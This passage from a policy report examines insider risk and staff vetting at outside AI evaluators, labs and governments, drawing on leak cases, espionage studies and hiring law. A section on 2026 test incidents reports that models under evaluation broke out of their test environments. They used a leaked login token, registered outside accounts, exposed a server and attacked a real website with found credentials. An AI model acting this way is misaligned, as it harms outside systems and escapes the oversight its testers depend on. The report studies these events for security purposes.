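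Outsiders took information from Mercor, one of the AI industry's suppliers, and that information helped a different group misuse access at another supplier. An evaluator could vet every employee well and still be exposed through information that a recruitment firm or software supplier holds about its work.

### The LLaMA leak

Of these cases, only the LLaMA leak is known to have involved the weights of a large language model. Meta had invited researchers at universities, companies, government bodies and civil-society groups to apply for access, considered the applications case by case, and let successful applicants download the model. About a week after Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

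No one has publicly established who leaked the weights. The leaker may have been an approved researcher, or someone who had obtained a researcher's download link or account. There is no public evidence that a government was behind the leak, and an intelligence service would have had little reason to give rivals a copy of what it had stolen. The leaker more likely acted from a belief that such models should be open to everyone.

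Meta checked whether applicants had a genuine research purpose but did not do personnel vetting. Deeper checks would have been slow and expensive for so many applicants, and they might not have helped much, because someone who believes in open research can have an excellent record and no foreign ties. Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers work with them there, but that would have made some research harder.

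The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about evaluators of guarded commercial models, because Meta would probably have chosen the recipients more carefully if it had thought the model dangerous. That July, it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Still, a single leak was enough to make LLaMA's weights public, and each researcher Meta approved increased the chance of one.

### Remote workers with false identities

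North Korea has placed thousands of technology workers in remote jobs abroad under false or stolen identities. A worker applies as an American, for example, and asks the employer to send a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there connects it to the internet and to a device that lets the worker control it from abroad. The worker does the job, often competently, and most of the salary goes to the North Korean government. These workers are planted insiders, although the state usually places them mainly to earn money despite international sanctions.

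In June 2025 US prosecutors described a scheme that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, including a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors alleged that between January and April 2024 someone abroad used a company laptop to access the contractor's files and took technical data covered by US arms-export rules. The contractor was not a frontier lab or an outside evaluator, but the allegation is a reason to doubt that these workers are only after wages.

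The best account of how such a worker gets past vetting comes from KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff to recognise phishing. In 2024 it hired a software engineer for its internal AI team. It held four video interviews, checked references and ran a background check, which found no problems because the applicant was using an American's stolen identity. The photograph on the application was a stock picture altered with AI. When the laptop arrived, the new employee began loading malware onto it, and KnowBe4's security team isolated the machine within about half an hour. The company said it lost no data.

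KnowBe4 was lucky that the worker did something so obvious on the first day, because one who had waited and done the job well would have been much harder to catch. AI also makes the deception easier to sustain. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired.

An evaluator that hires remote contractors for short jobs could face the same problem. It would be safer if someone it trusted handed each contractor the laptop in person, since the trick depends on the employer never meeting the person who does the work. It is not publicly known how many evaluators hire remotely without a meeting.

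### Are labs softer, or do they have more to steal?

The known cases are spread across several kinds of organisation:

| Organisation | Case | What got out | How it came to light | Publicly known checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Ding at Google | More than 14,000 pages on chips and data centres | A tip from outside the company | US immigration checks |
| Frontier lab | Alfozan at OpenAI; he denies the charge | Recordings of dozens of meetings, according to prosecutors | A hidden device in a meeting room | US immigration checks |
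| Contractor to a lab | Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | The group showed a reporter | None |
| Approved outside researchers | LLaMA | Full model weights | Someone posted a public link | Review of research purpose |
| AI defence contractor | Remote worker with a false identity | Export-controlled data, according to prosecutors | Not public | None |
| Security-training company | Remote worker at KnowBe4 | Nothing, according to the company | Malware on a new laptop | Interviews, references and a background check |

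In two of the cases in the table, US prosecutors charged an AI lab's own employee. No organisation known to test models for dangerous capabilities appears in the table, unless the Mythos contractor was one. Labs employ many more people than evaluators do and hold things that evaluators don't, so this difference doesn't show that labs are easier to penetrate. Ding, for example, wanted to build a computing platform in China, and an evaluator's test results would have been useless for that.

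The evidence that labs are better at detection is mixed. Google missed Ding's uploads for 19 months despite having a large security team. OpenAI found the device in its conference room within days, but if Alfozan made his other recordings earlier, it had missed those. The labs did much better once they had something to investigate. Google used its logs to reconstruct what Ding had uploaded, and OpenAI's cameras helped to identify Alfozan. A small evaluator with a similar lead might be unable to work out what an employee had taken, and the public would then probably never hear of the theft.

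Also, only some kinds of theft reach court. To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, US prosecutors must prove that the information was secret and that it was valuable for that reason. Ding's lawyers disputed this for the documents he took, and the trial lasted 11 days. A lab that learned an evaluator had leaked a jailbreak might prefer to fix the flaw quietly and close the evaluator's account, because a trial would bring publicity and might require the lab to discuss the flaw.

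The known cases are also biased towards careless people. Ding advertised his Google experience on stage, the Mythos group gave a reporter a demonstration, and whoever leaked LLaMA did so in public. An agent working for an intelligence service would try to avoid such exposure, whether at a lab or an evaluator, so any such agents are less likely to appear in a table of known cases.

The absence of a confirmed evaluator case proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10,000 people at labs and 300 at evaluators have access to secrets, and that each has a 0.02% chance of stealing some in a given year. Over three years, we would expect six thefts at labs and about 0.2 at evaluators. If 30% of lab thefts and 15% of evaluator thefts became public, we would expect to hear of about two lab thefts and would have a 97% chance of hearing of no evaluator thefts.

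Even if evaluators' staff were 20 times as likely to steal as lab staff, there would still be a 58% chance of hearing of no case at an evaluator. Someone who had thought this higher rate and an equal rate equally likely should therefore lower their estimate for the higher rate only from 50% to about 37%.

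## What vetting and security do outside evaluators have today?

At least one leading nonprofit evaluator, METR, runs background checks on the people it hires. But most of its published measures limit what each employee can see or make stolen logins harder to use. They would do less to reveal an employee who was secretly working for someone else.

Some evaluators publish less about their security than METR does, partly because describing defences in public helps attackers. The labs that give these evaluators access may know far more about their security than the public does.

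### METR's controls

METR wrote in *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) that it conducts background and reference checks during hiring, but it did not explain what the background checks cover. An auditor's report, METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), lists Checkr, an American company that screens job applicants, as the supplier. Checkr sells checks of very different depths, so knowing the supplier gives little indication of how thorough METR's checks are.

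The auditor's report includes a control that requires background checks on new METR employees. The matching control for contractors requires a signed confidentiality agreement but does not mention a background check. METR may check contractors anyway, but the difference could matter because contractors have helped run its infrastructure, and someone who maintains a system can often see more of it than the researchers who use it.

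After hiring, METR relies heavily on limiting who knows what. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels. The most restricted level includes the abilities of unreleased models, the dates of tests and the names of the labs involved. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work in a separate, private copy of METR's code.

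These limits should reduce the damage one disloyal employee can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR has 30 staff and assigns five to a test. If a foreign intelligence service already had an agent on the staff, chosen without regard to that test, there would be only a one-in-six chance that the agent was assigned to it. A service that recruited someone for the test would have better odds, because published papers show who tends to work on which subjects.

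New staff also get one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking sensitive questions. This seems well suited to the early stages of recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, when a friendly stranger asks for something that sounds almost public. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry displayed on the screen outside a meeting room, or an employee's bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model reveals information, because it narrows down which models METR does have.

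METR logs and reviews slips and near misses. It encourages staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel and praises people who handle confidential information carefully. Staff who are used to admitting small mistakes may be more willing to mention an odd consulting offer, although METR does not describe the channel as a place to report suspicious approaches.

The technical controls are strong against the phishing methods that state hackers have used on AI experts. METR accepts only logins that use FIDO2, the technology behind passkeys, so TA419's fake Microsoft login page would not have captured a usable login. Most services also accept logins only from devices that METR has approved, and those computers run only programs on an approved list.

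That list would probably have blocked the malware that a North Korean worker tried to load at KnowBe4. But if the worker had simply done the job, METR's controls might not have revealed anything, because METR would have supplied the approved laptop and login key. An accomplice can also attach a remote-control device to a laptop without installing a program.

METR sends the logs from most of its platforms to one system, which looks for signs of stolen accounts and unauthorised access to data. If nobody resolves an alert within 12 hours, the system escalates it. Outside experts advise METR on security, and METR carries out tests and audits at least once a year.

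METR says its confidentiality rules mainly address leaks through conversation and its infrastructure, with some benefit against insiders. Its account doesn't mention repeating background checks after hiring, or requiring staff to report foreign contacts, travel or second jobs. METR's published practices therefore include some of the measures at the third security level in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, but not the rules on staff's private lives added at the fourth.

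### What a SOC 2 Type 1 report certifies

In a SOC 2 report, a format designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an independent auditor examines how an organisation protects data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. METR has a Type 1 report for 1 August 2025, which Insight Assurance audited and signed that December.

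Suppose, for example, that an organisation requires background checks for new employees. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether that rule is a sensible part of the organisation's controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would typically also pick some recent hires and ask for evidence that they were checked. Neither report would normally establish whether the checks were good enough to catch someone sent by an intelligence service.

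The auditor examined only the platform METR runs its evaluations on. The report leaves out developers' test areas, accounts outside the live system, and the data centres of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. It covers the SOC 2 category of security but not availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, though many of the security controls also help keep information secret.

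Some details of METR's access controls are more informative than the certificate. METR reviews access rights every quarter and gives staff only the access their roles require. When someone leaves, it has three days to remove their access. Three days may be fine for an employee who resigns on good terms, but it would be slow for someone suspected of theft. Google suspended Linwei Ding's access within an hour of learning about his start-up. METR could presumably act faster than its deadline in an emergency.

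The auditor's favourable opinion depends on the controls operating as described. Mistakes can still open gaps, as when METR left a database route open in 2026. That mistake came months after the date the auditor examined, so it does not make the opinion wrong, but it illustrates why labs might also want a Type 2 report.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes some of the same principles as METR's statement, in less detail. Apollo tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical, ties access to each person's role and keeps logs. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify lowering it. Apollo also removes anyone with a financial interest in a lab from evaluations of that lab. It presents this as a safeguard against bias, but it could also reduce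 one motive for leaking.

In November 2025 Apollo Research was working towards SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Its published norms do not mention background checks, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't run them. In an older, undated policy, Apollo wrote that it did not discuss its information-security practices in public "for obvious reasons". It now invites partners with concerns about sensitive information to ask for details of its security programme.

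That older policy also describes an internal system that can hide the name and developer of the model under test from Apollo's own researchers, who see "model 1" instead. For work on a model's internals, Apollo offered to use a guarded room at the lab with no connection to outside networks. An insider would find it much harder to copy files out of such a room, although they could still remember what they had seen.

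Job advertisements suggest that Apollo Research built up its security staff only recently. Its early 2026 advertisement *Security Operations Engineer* was for a "founding" engineer to work with a part-time chief information security officer. The engineer's projects were to include the first company-wide security training, with practice phishing messages. Another advertisement, *Senior Security Engineer*, described the post as Apollo's first dedicated security hire. By then Apollo had tested models for several labs.

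Engineers can provide good security without a dedicated security employee. But Apollo's engineers also had research systems to build, and a part-time security chief would have had limited time to investigate if someone approached a colleague in an unusual way. Apollo's London office was in a building shared with the London Initiative for Safe AI, which gives office space to AI safety researchers. RAND's warning about shared workspaces may apply there, though the two organisations may have had separate rooms.

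Apollo had more security capacity later in 2026. A newer advertisement, also titled *Senior Security Engineer*, describes a three-person infrastructure and security team that Apollo planned to expand. Apollo also intended to redesign its network so that one stolen password or compromised device would expose less. It called itself "both a target and a testbed", partly because its staff run so many AI agents. In a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Apollo said it wanted to defend against "external and internal, human and non-human adversaries".

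The newer advertisement lists a screening interview, a take-home test, three technical interviews and a final interview with the chief executive. It does not mention vetting, but employers often run background checks only after offering someone a job, so Apollo may still do so.

### How much evaluators disclose

Published information about the two evaluators differs most on background checks and outside certification:

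| Evaluator | Background checks on staff | Security staff | Outside certification | Limits on who sees what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Stated for employees, without their depth | Partly stated: engineering and operations staff share duties, with advice from outside experts | Stated: SOC 2 Type 1 for one platform | Stated in detail |
| Apollo Research | Nothing found | Stated: an infrastructure and security team of three | Partly stated: working towards certification in November 2025 | Stated in outline |
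| Irregular, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and Transluce | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Nothing found" means that Apollo's published policies and the job advertisements don't mention background checks. "Not checked" means that the comparison doesn't cover those four organisations' own policies. They may have stronger controls than METR, and Irregular specialises in security.

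The table is therefore poor evidence about evaluators in general. METR and Apollo are also among the best-known evaluators and work with several labs, so they face more pressure to satisfy a lab's security team than a researcher with one small project would.

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access to frontier models as of May 2026. An evaluator that works with four labs may therefore have to answer four sets of security questions, and may pass some and fail others. The paper recommends that a lab assess an evaluator's security before granting access. Some labs already make such demands, since Apollo's advertisements mention certification "as needed to meet partner requirements", but the advertisements don't specify whether those requirements include checks on staff.

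### Government evaluators

UK AISI is part of a government department, so its staff go through government screening. The first step is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. In its 2025 job advertisements, UK AISI required this screening for appointment, strongly preferred candidates eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, and warned that some posts might need a higher clearance.

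A Counter-Terrorist Check includes a search of MI5's records, which a nonprofit can't search itself. The next level, Security Check, adds a review of finances. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive posts, includes a long interview about the person's private life. These three levels are therefore much closer to a check for foreign influence than the baseline standard is. A UK AISI employee who had passed only the baseline might have been checked no more thoroughly than an employee of a careful private company.

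CAISI, its US counterpart, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. US federal employees undergo a background investigation that includes a fingerprint check against criminal records. The investigation is more thorough for posts where someone could do more harm. Anyone who needs access to classified material must also get a security clearance, which involves questions about foreign contacts, travel, debts and past conduct.

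These rules give government evaluators a firmer minimum than private ones have, but it isn't possible to tell from them how many model testers hold a high clearance. They also don't automatically protect a test that a government body shares with an outside partner. If a cleared employee sends a jailbreak to a university researcher for a second opinion, keeping it secret then depends on the researcher.

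### Universities and contract workers

Universities' research-security rules were designed mainly to protect publicly funded research. In the United States, senior researchers who apply for federal money must disclose their outside positions and funding, including any from abroad. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also barred members of what it calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes from federally funded projects. These checks depend largely on honest answers, although false answers can lead to prosecution or the loss of a grant.

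An AI evaluation could fall outside this system. If a lab pays a university group directly, or gives it free access, there is no federal grant application to trigger the disclosures. Even under a federal grant, a doctoral student who runs most of the queries might not have to disclose anything, because the rules focus on senior staff. The university or the lab could still set its own conditions.

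Visa screening covers some students but is a poor substitute for vetting. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Britain requires students and researchers from many countries to get approval before they study certain sensitive technical subjects. These checks happen before the person arrives and are usually not tied to a particular AI model. They do not apply to citizens, and they cannot detect recruitment by a foreign intelligence service two years into a doctorate.

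Student access is probably the least predictable part of a university evaluation. One lab may insist on a named login for each person, while at another, a professor may sign the agreement and then let several students share the account, which would make a leak very hard to trace. No public figures show how common account sharing is, so I would treat it as something for labs to ask about, not as a known weakness of university evaluators.

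Contract workers may pass through even more organisations before they get access to a model. A lab might hire a supplier that recruits through an agency. The supplier could run thorough checks, but the lab would have to ask which company did them and whether they covered temporary staff.

### What labs publish about their own staff

Labs also disclose little about personnel vetting. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI were among the technology companies increasing their checks on staff and applicants because of concern about Chinese espionage. Outsiders could not tell from the report whether the companies repeated the checks or what would lead them to reject someone.

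The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to running background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the weights of unreleased models or to the systems that control that access. Signatories can use other measures instead, if those protect the model equally well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

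The promise focuses on weights, so it does not clearly cover an outside evaluator who only queries a model, and it may not cover every lab employee who knows about an unfixed jailbreak. Labs' public commitment to vet people is therefore weaker for the secrets evaluators are most likely to hold than for weights.

Some labs acknowledge limits on what they can do about insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic revised the security standard for its more dangerous models. The revised version excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers it was meant to stop. Anthropic may still have had defences against these insiders, but it did not claim the standard would be enough to stop them.

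OpenAI has more outside certification than METR. According to OpenAI, its products have a SOC 2 Type 2 report and several ISO certifications. These reassure customers who put their data into ChatGPT, but they do not necessarily cover the research systems where OpenAI develops its next model, and they do not show how thorough its background checks are.

The labs' clearest advantage is their ability to investigate people after hiring them. Google had security staff who could interview Ding and reconstruct his uploads, and OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from US intelligence agencies. METR says it has good logs, but it has far fewer people to follow up a suspicion. The difference in background checks before hiring is much less clear from the published evidence.

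### Monitoring during the 2026 testing incidents

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI models under test went beyond the systems they were meant to attack. The incidents give a rare view of evaluators' monitoring in practice, but they provide no evidence about staff vetting, because neither involved espionage or a disloyal employee.

UK AISI began a cybersecurity evaluation on 25 July in which models had to break into three connected simulated networks and find hidden text. UK AISI gave the models internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that would normally block malicious requests. It did not tell them exactly how they could and couldn't use the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

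In one of the OpenAI events, the model used a login token that the other lab's model had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other event, the model made a server inside the test environment reachable from the internet. The server held code for exploiting a known software flaw, but the setup did not work, and there was no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

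UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. UK AISI stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour, which is a good response time. Detection itself took up to three days, depending on when the events occurred. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity.

At Irregular, a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet, although Irregular had told them they had no access. The fictional target in one test happened to have the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and began an audit. OpenAI does not explain how Irregular discovered the problem or how long the connection had been open, so the case is weaker evidence about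 the speed of Irregular's monitoring.

UK AISI's success is reassuring about insiders who copy many files, because that could also cause unusual data transfers. It is much less reassuring about jailbreaks, which can be short enough to memorize. Even a system that records every query would have trouble distinguishing theft from ordinary work, because evaluators are paid to try malicious requests.

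After the incidents, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing that was to cover isolation, monitoring, credential handling and how quickly evaluators report incidents, among other things. Its list did not include background checks on evaluators' staff. The omission is unsurprising because vetting would not have prevented either incident, but it means the review may not have changed how OpenAI deals with insiders.

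### Limited staff and money

Good security takes up a larger share of a small evaluator's budget than of a lab's. One full-time security specialist would be about 3% of the staff at a 30-person evaluator, while the same share at a 1,000-person lab would be 30 specialists. The lab could have people on duty at night, separate teams for investigations and network security, and someone with experience of espionage cases. The evaluator would have no security specialist available when its only one was on holiday.

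Security specialists are expensive too. In the second half of 2026, Apollo offered security engineers between $214,000 and $280,000 a year in San Francisco and said it hoped to raise salaries soon. Background checks cost much less than an extra engineer, so a lack of money more plausibly explains limited monitoring than a complete absence of checks.

Spending on security also competes with spending on the tests themselves. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers describe evaluations that use more and more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so one Apollo security engineer's annual salary could buy at least two.

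Some testers told Axios that labs now give them days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to get. An evaluator with so little time needs to have vetted its staff before the model arrives. Otherwise, it may be tempted to bring in a contractor whose checks are unfinished. Several testers may also have to share one connection to the model. If they share a login too, the lab will find it harder to work out who leaked something.

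The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading labs, says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in controlling who tests their models, but the small number of established evaluators supports the claim. The shortage also gives labs a reason to help evaluators improve their security, because a lab that rejects one may struggle to find another with the same skills.

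Evaluators have less bargaining power than this might suggest, since labs grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators have to "stay on their good side". A lab can use its stronger position to insist on better vetting, and an evaluator will probably agree if it can afford to. But an evaluator could also be reluctant to admit doubts about one of its own staff because it depends on the lab for access.

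## What can a background check find, and who may run one?

A background check can find a criminal conviction or an unpaid debt, and it can expose an invented degree. It rarely finds a secret loyalty, because people who work for a foreign intelligence service often have ordinary records. A small nonprofit can lawfully order most of the checks that a frontier lab can, but neither can search a government's intelligence files, where a link to a foreign service is most likely to appear.

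### The ladder of checks

The table lists checks roughly from simplest to most intrusive. Its figures for private checks are rough estimates because suppliers' prices vary. For clearances and continuing review, it uses US government figures.

| Check | What it can reveal | Rough cost and time | Can a small nonprofit run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | A forged or borrowed identity; no permission to work | Up to about $20; minutes to days | Yes |
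| References and past jobs | Invented jobs or degrees; misconduct, if a referee mentions it | Staff time, or up to about $100; days to two weeks | Yes |
| Criminal record | Convictions in the places searched | $20 to $100; days to two weeks | Yes, within legal limits |
| Finances | Bankruptcies, heavy borrowing and missed payments | $10 to $50; minutes to days | Usually, though some US states restrict it |
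| Foreign contacts | Relatives, jobs and funding abroad, if the person discloses them | Staff time, or thousands of dollars for an investigator | Yes, but only by asking and searching public sources |
| Government clearance | Most of the above, plus matches in government files | $455 to $5,890; two to three months for the investigation alone | Only with a government sponsor |
| Continuing review | New arrests, debts or contacts | $91.80 a year | Its own version, but not the government's |

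Every other check depends on the identity check, as KnowBe4 found when it hired a North Korean worker. *Safeguarding National Security by Strengthening Identity Verification Procedures* (2026), by INSA, a US association for the intelligence and security industry, warns that workers who hide their identity and location could use their jobs for espionage or sabotage.

References and financial checks provide limited information. Many former employers confirm only dates and job titles, for fear of being sued. A credit report lists loans and missed payments but not income, so it would not show a monthly fee from a fake consultancy.

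An employer can ask about foreign contacts on a form like the one in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, and can search public sources in the languages an applicant has worked in. The search might find an undisclosed company or a second job, but it would not find a foreign intelligence handler whom the applicant leaves off the form.

A clearance goes further because government investigators can interview neighbours and colleagues and search official files. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US government investigations. Its prices rose by 10% in fiscal year 2026, to $455 for the investigation behind a secret clearance and $5,890 for a top-secret one, according to the trade blog post *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*. DCSA (2025) kept the same prices for fiscal year 2027.

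The wait costs an employer more than the fee does. Between April and June 2026, investigations took an average of 82 days for high-risk posts and 57 for moderate-risk posts, excluding the paperwork beforehand and the decision afterwards, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The lowest salary Apollo advertised for a security engineer in San Francisco was $214,000 a year, which comes to about $48,000 over 82 days. The new employee could work on public models in the meantime, but an evaluator given only one week with an unreleased model couldn't wait for the result.

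### What US and UK law allow

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report from a screening company such as Checkr. The employer must tell the applicant about the check in a separate written notice and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant based even partly on the report, the employer must send them a copy and an explanation of their rights. Seeing the report helps protect applicants from mistakes, such as someone else's conviction under the same name, but it also lets a planted applicant see which record to fix before applying to another evaluator.

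Federal law also bars most private employers from using a lie detector to screen applicants. Some states add their own restrictions. In California, where many AI organisations work, most employers can't ask about criminal history until they make a conditional job offer. The state also limits credit checks to certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets, so an evaluator could probably justify a credit check for staff who see a lab's confidential material.

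Discrimination law restricts how an employer chooses whom to check. US employers with at least four staff generally can't reject a citizen, a refugee or a recent permanent resident because of citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas don't have that protection, but the law still bars discrimination against them over national origin. An evaluator that ran deeper checks only on staff born in China would therefore risk a legal claim. It could avoid most of that risk by running the same checks on everyone with the same access.

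The UK's Equality Act covers employers of any size and treats nationality and national origin as part of race. It has an exception for proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but a private evaluator couldn't assume that a tribunal would accept its view of the threat.

British data protection law requires an employer to have a lawful reason for each check, to tell people about it and to collect no more than it needs. Consent is usually a weak reason, because an applicant who wants the job will find it hard to refuse. Employers therefore tend to rely on a legitimate interest, such as protecting a lab's secrets. An evaluator could probably defend a financial check on someone who stores unfixed jailbreaks, but not on the person who organises its events. For most jobs, a British employer can see only "unspent" convictions, meaning those the law does not yet treat as past.

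In both the US and the UK, a private organisation needs a sponsor to get security clearances for its staff. A US company normally needs a contract that involves classified material, sponsorship from a government agency or an already cleared company, and a clearance for the company itself. In the UK, a government department or an approved contractor must sponsor the person. A lab's unreleased model isn't classified just because the lab keeps it secret, however valuable it is. An evaluator that tests it under a private contract would therefore have no way to get its staff cleared, and the lab would be in much the same position. Classified work for CAISI or UK AISI could provide a sponsor.

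### People who have lived in several countries

Private employers have no worldwide criminal-record database to search. Suppose an applicant grew up in Brazil, took a doctorate in Switzerland and worked in Canada before moving to London. A British criminal-record check would cover only their time in Britain. The evaluator could ask for a police certificate from each of the other countries, but the applicant might have to apply in person or send fingerprints, and a certificate could take months to arrive.

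Credit histories rarely cross borders. A new arrival's file may be blank because they have no debts or because all their debts are abroad. Records can also be hard to match by name, since a Chinese or Arabic name can have several English spellings and many people may share it.

A foreign state can also falsify its own records. Police in the applicant's home country could issue a clean certificate to an agent, and a state university could confirm a degree the agent never took. Foreign records are therefore more useful for finding ordinary fraudsters than for finding agents of the state that issued them.

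Governments can find more because they can ask allied services and search their own intelligence, but they have gaps too. DCSA charges an extra $900 for international coverage, according to the trade blog post *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*. British clearances normally require UK residence, usually about five years for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because investigators need enough history to examine. An applicant may fall short of the residence requirement without having done anything suspicious.

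### What is known about people who became spies

The best public evidence comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department body set up after a Navy radioman was found to have spied for the Soviet Union for almost 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public information on 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, and groups them by when their offences began.

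| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Volunteered | 34 of 67 known | 47 | 39 of 66 known |
| Main motive was money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Main motive was loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 16 | 18 | 34 |

In all, 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began spying, even though the government had investigated them much more thoroughly than an evaluator could. That doesn't make clearances useless, because millions of Americans have held one since 1947 and 138 known spies is a tiny proportion of them. Nobody knows how many would-be spies the process turned away or discouraged from applying.

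Most insiders who harm their organisation seem to turn against it after they are hired. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, examined 83 people convicted of removing material from the Defense Department without permission. It cites earlier research that people rarely join an organisation intending to harm it. The 83 were 35 on average when they began. Even a perfect check at hiring could not have found a decision someone made ten years later.

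But some had turned before they were hired. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an American academic, in the late 1970s and told him to look for a government job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, received a top-secret clearance and spied for about 30 years with his wife's help. The couple took no payment and, like Ana Montes, acted mainly out of conviction. Cuba also prepared agents for vetting. Montes's training there in 1985 included practice lie-detector tests.

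Nearly three-fifths of the people in Herbig's study volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. Warnings about flattering strangers on LinkedIn do little to stop someone who has already decided to sell secrets. Of the 87 people who were recruited, foreign intelligence services recruited 57 and friends or relatives recruited 30. The first request to an evaluator's employee might therefore come from someone they have known for years.

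Of the 62 who had no clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. Herbig found that the share without a clearance rose to 43% in the latest group, though her database had also begun to include more offences that do not require classified information. Still, the accomplice cases show a limit of vetting at evaluators, because a check on an employee doesn't normally cover a partner who shares their home office.

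Money was the most common main motive overall, but loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common in the latest group. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all begun before 1980. This is weak evidence that coercion is rare at AI evaluators, since everyone in the study was American and many probably had no relatives within a foreign government's reach. People who spy under threat may also be less likely to end up in court than people who volunteer at an embassy.

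The two PERSEREC studies seem to disagree about debt. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 people, a third of the total, while Jaros and colleagues found that financial problems were among the least common warning signs. The difference may come partly from how they counted. Jaros and colleagues compared each person's behaviour with 75 specific grounds for refusing a clearance, several of them financial, whereas Herbig used a broader category for debt. Their samples also differed. Another 36 people in Herbig's study reportedly wanted money but had no debts.

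The warning signs Jaros and colleagues found most often concerned foreign ties, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. How someone handles protected information is hard to separate from the theft itself, and an employer can't observe it before hiring them. The researchers also looked for signs used in assessing threats of violence, such as planning or a major life event, and found at least one in 65 of the 83 cases. In 32 cases, other people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. They concluded that such signs were more useful in practice than the clearance criteria.

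Neither study compared spies with loyal colleagues. If 78% of loyal staff also had a major life event or another of the signs, the signs would not help tell the two groups apart. Both studies also include only people who were caught.

### Continuing review

If most insiders turn after they are hired, an employer needs to keep paying attention. INSA's *Human Resources and Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020) argues that screening at hiring and infrequent later checks are not enough, because a person's behaviour usually changes over time and shows warning signs.

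The US government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. DCSA stopped offering most such reinvestigations at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search records for changes and send alerts to investigators. The service costs agencies $91.80 a person each year, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*, so covering 60 people would cost about $5,500. A nonprofit without a government sponsor can't subscribe, but it can pay a private company to watch for new criminal records if its staff have given valid permission.

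Automatic alerts also create work. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026) reports that DCSA's backlog of cases grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter because of an influx of alerts that needed follow-up. An evaluator with 60 staff would get few alerts, but it might have nobody trained to judge them.

Later checks sometimes catch spies. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine lie-detector test in October 1995. That led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and they arrested him in November 1996. Private employers mostly can't use lie detectors this way, so they depend more on what staff tell them.

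Staff may lie about their foreign contacts. A contractor in Hawaii who gave secrets to a young Chinese woman had to report such contacts, but he listed her under a masculine version of her name. An employer can't catch every lie, but a reporting rule still helps honest staff who are unsure whether a new acquaintance is worth mentioning.

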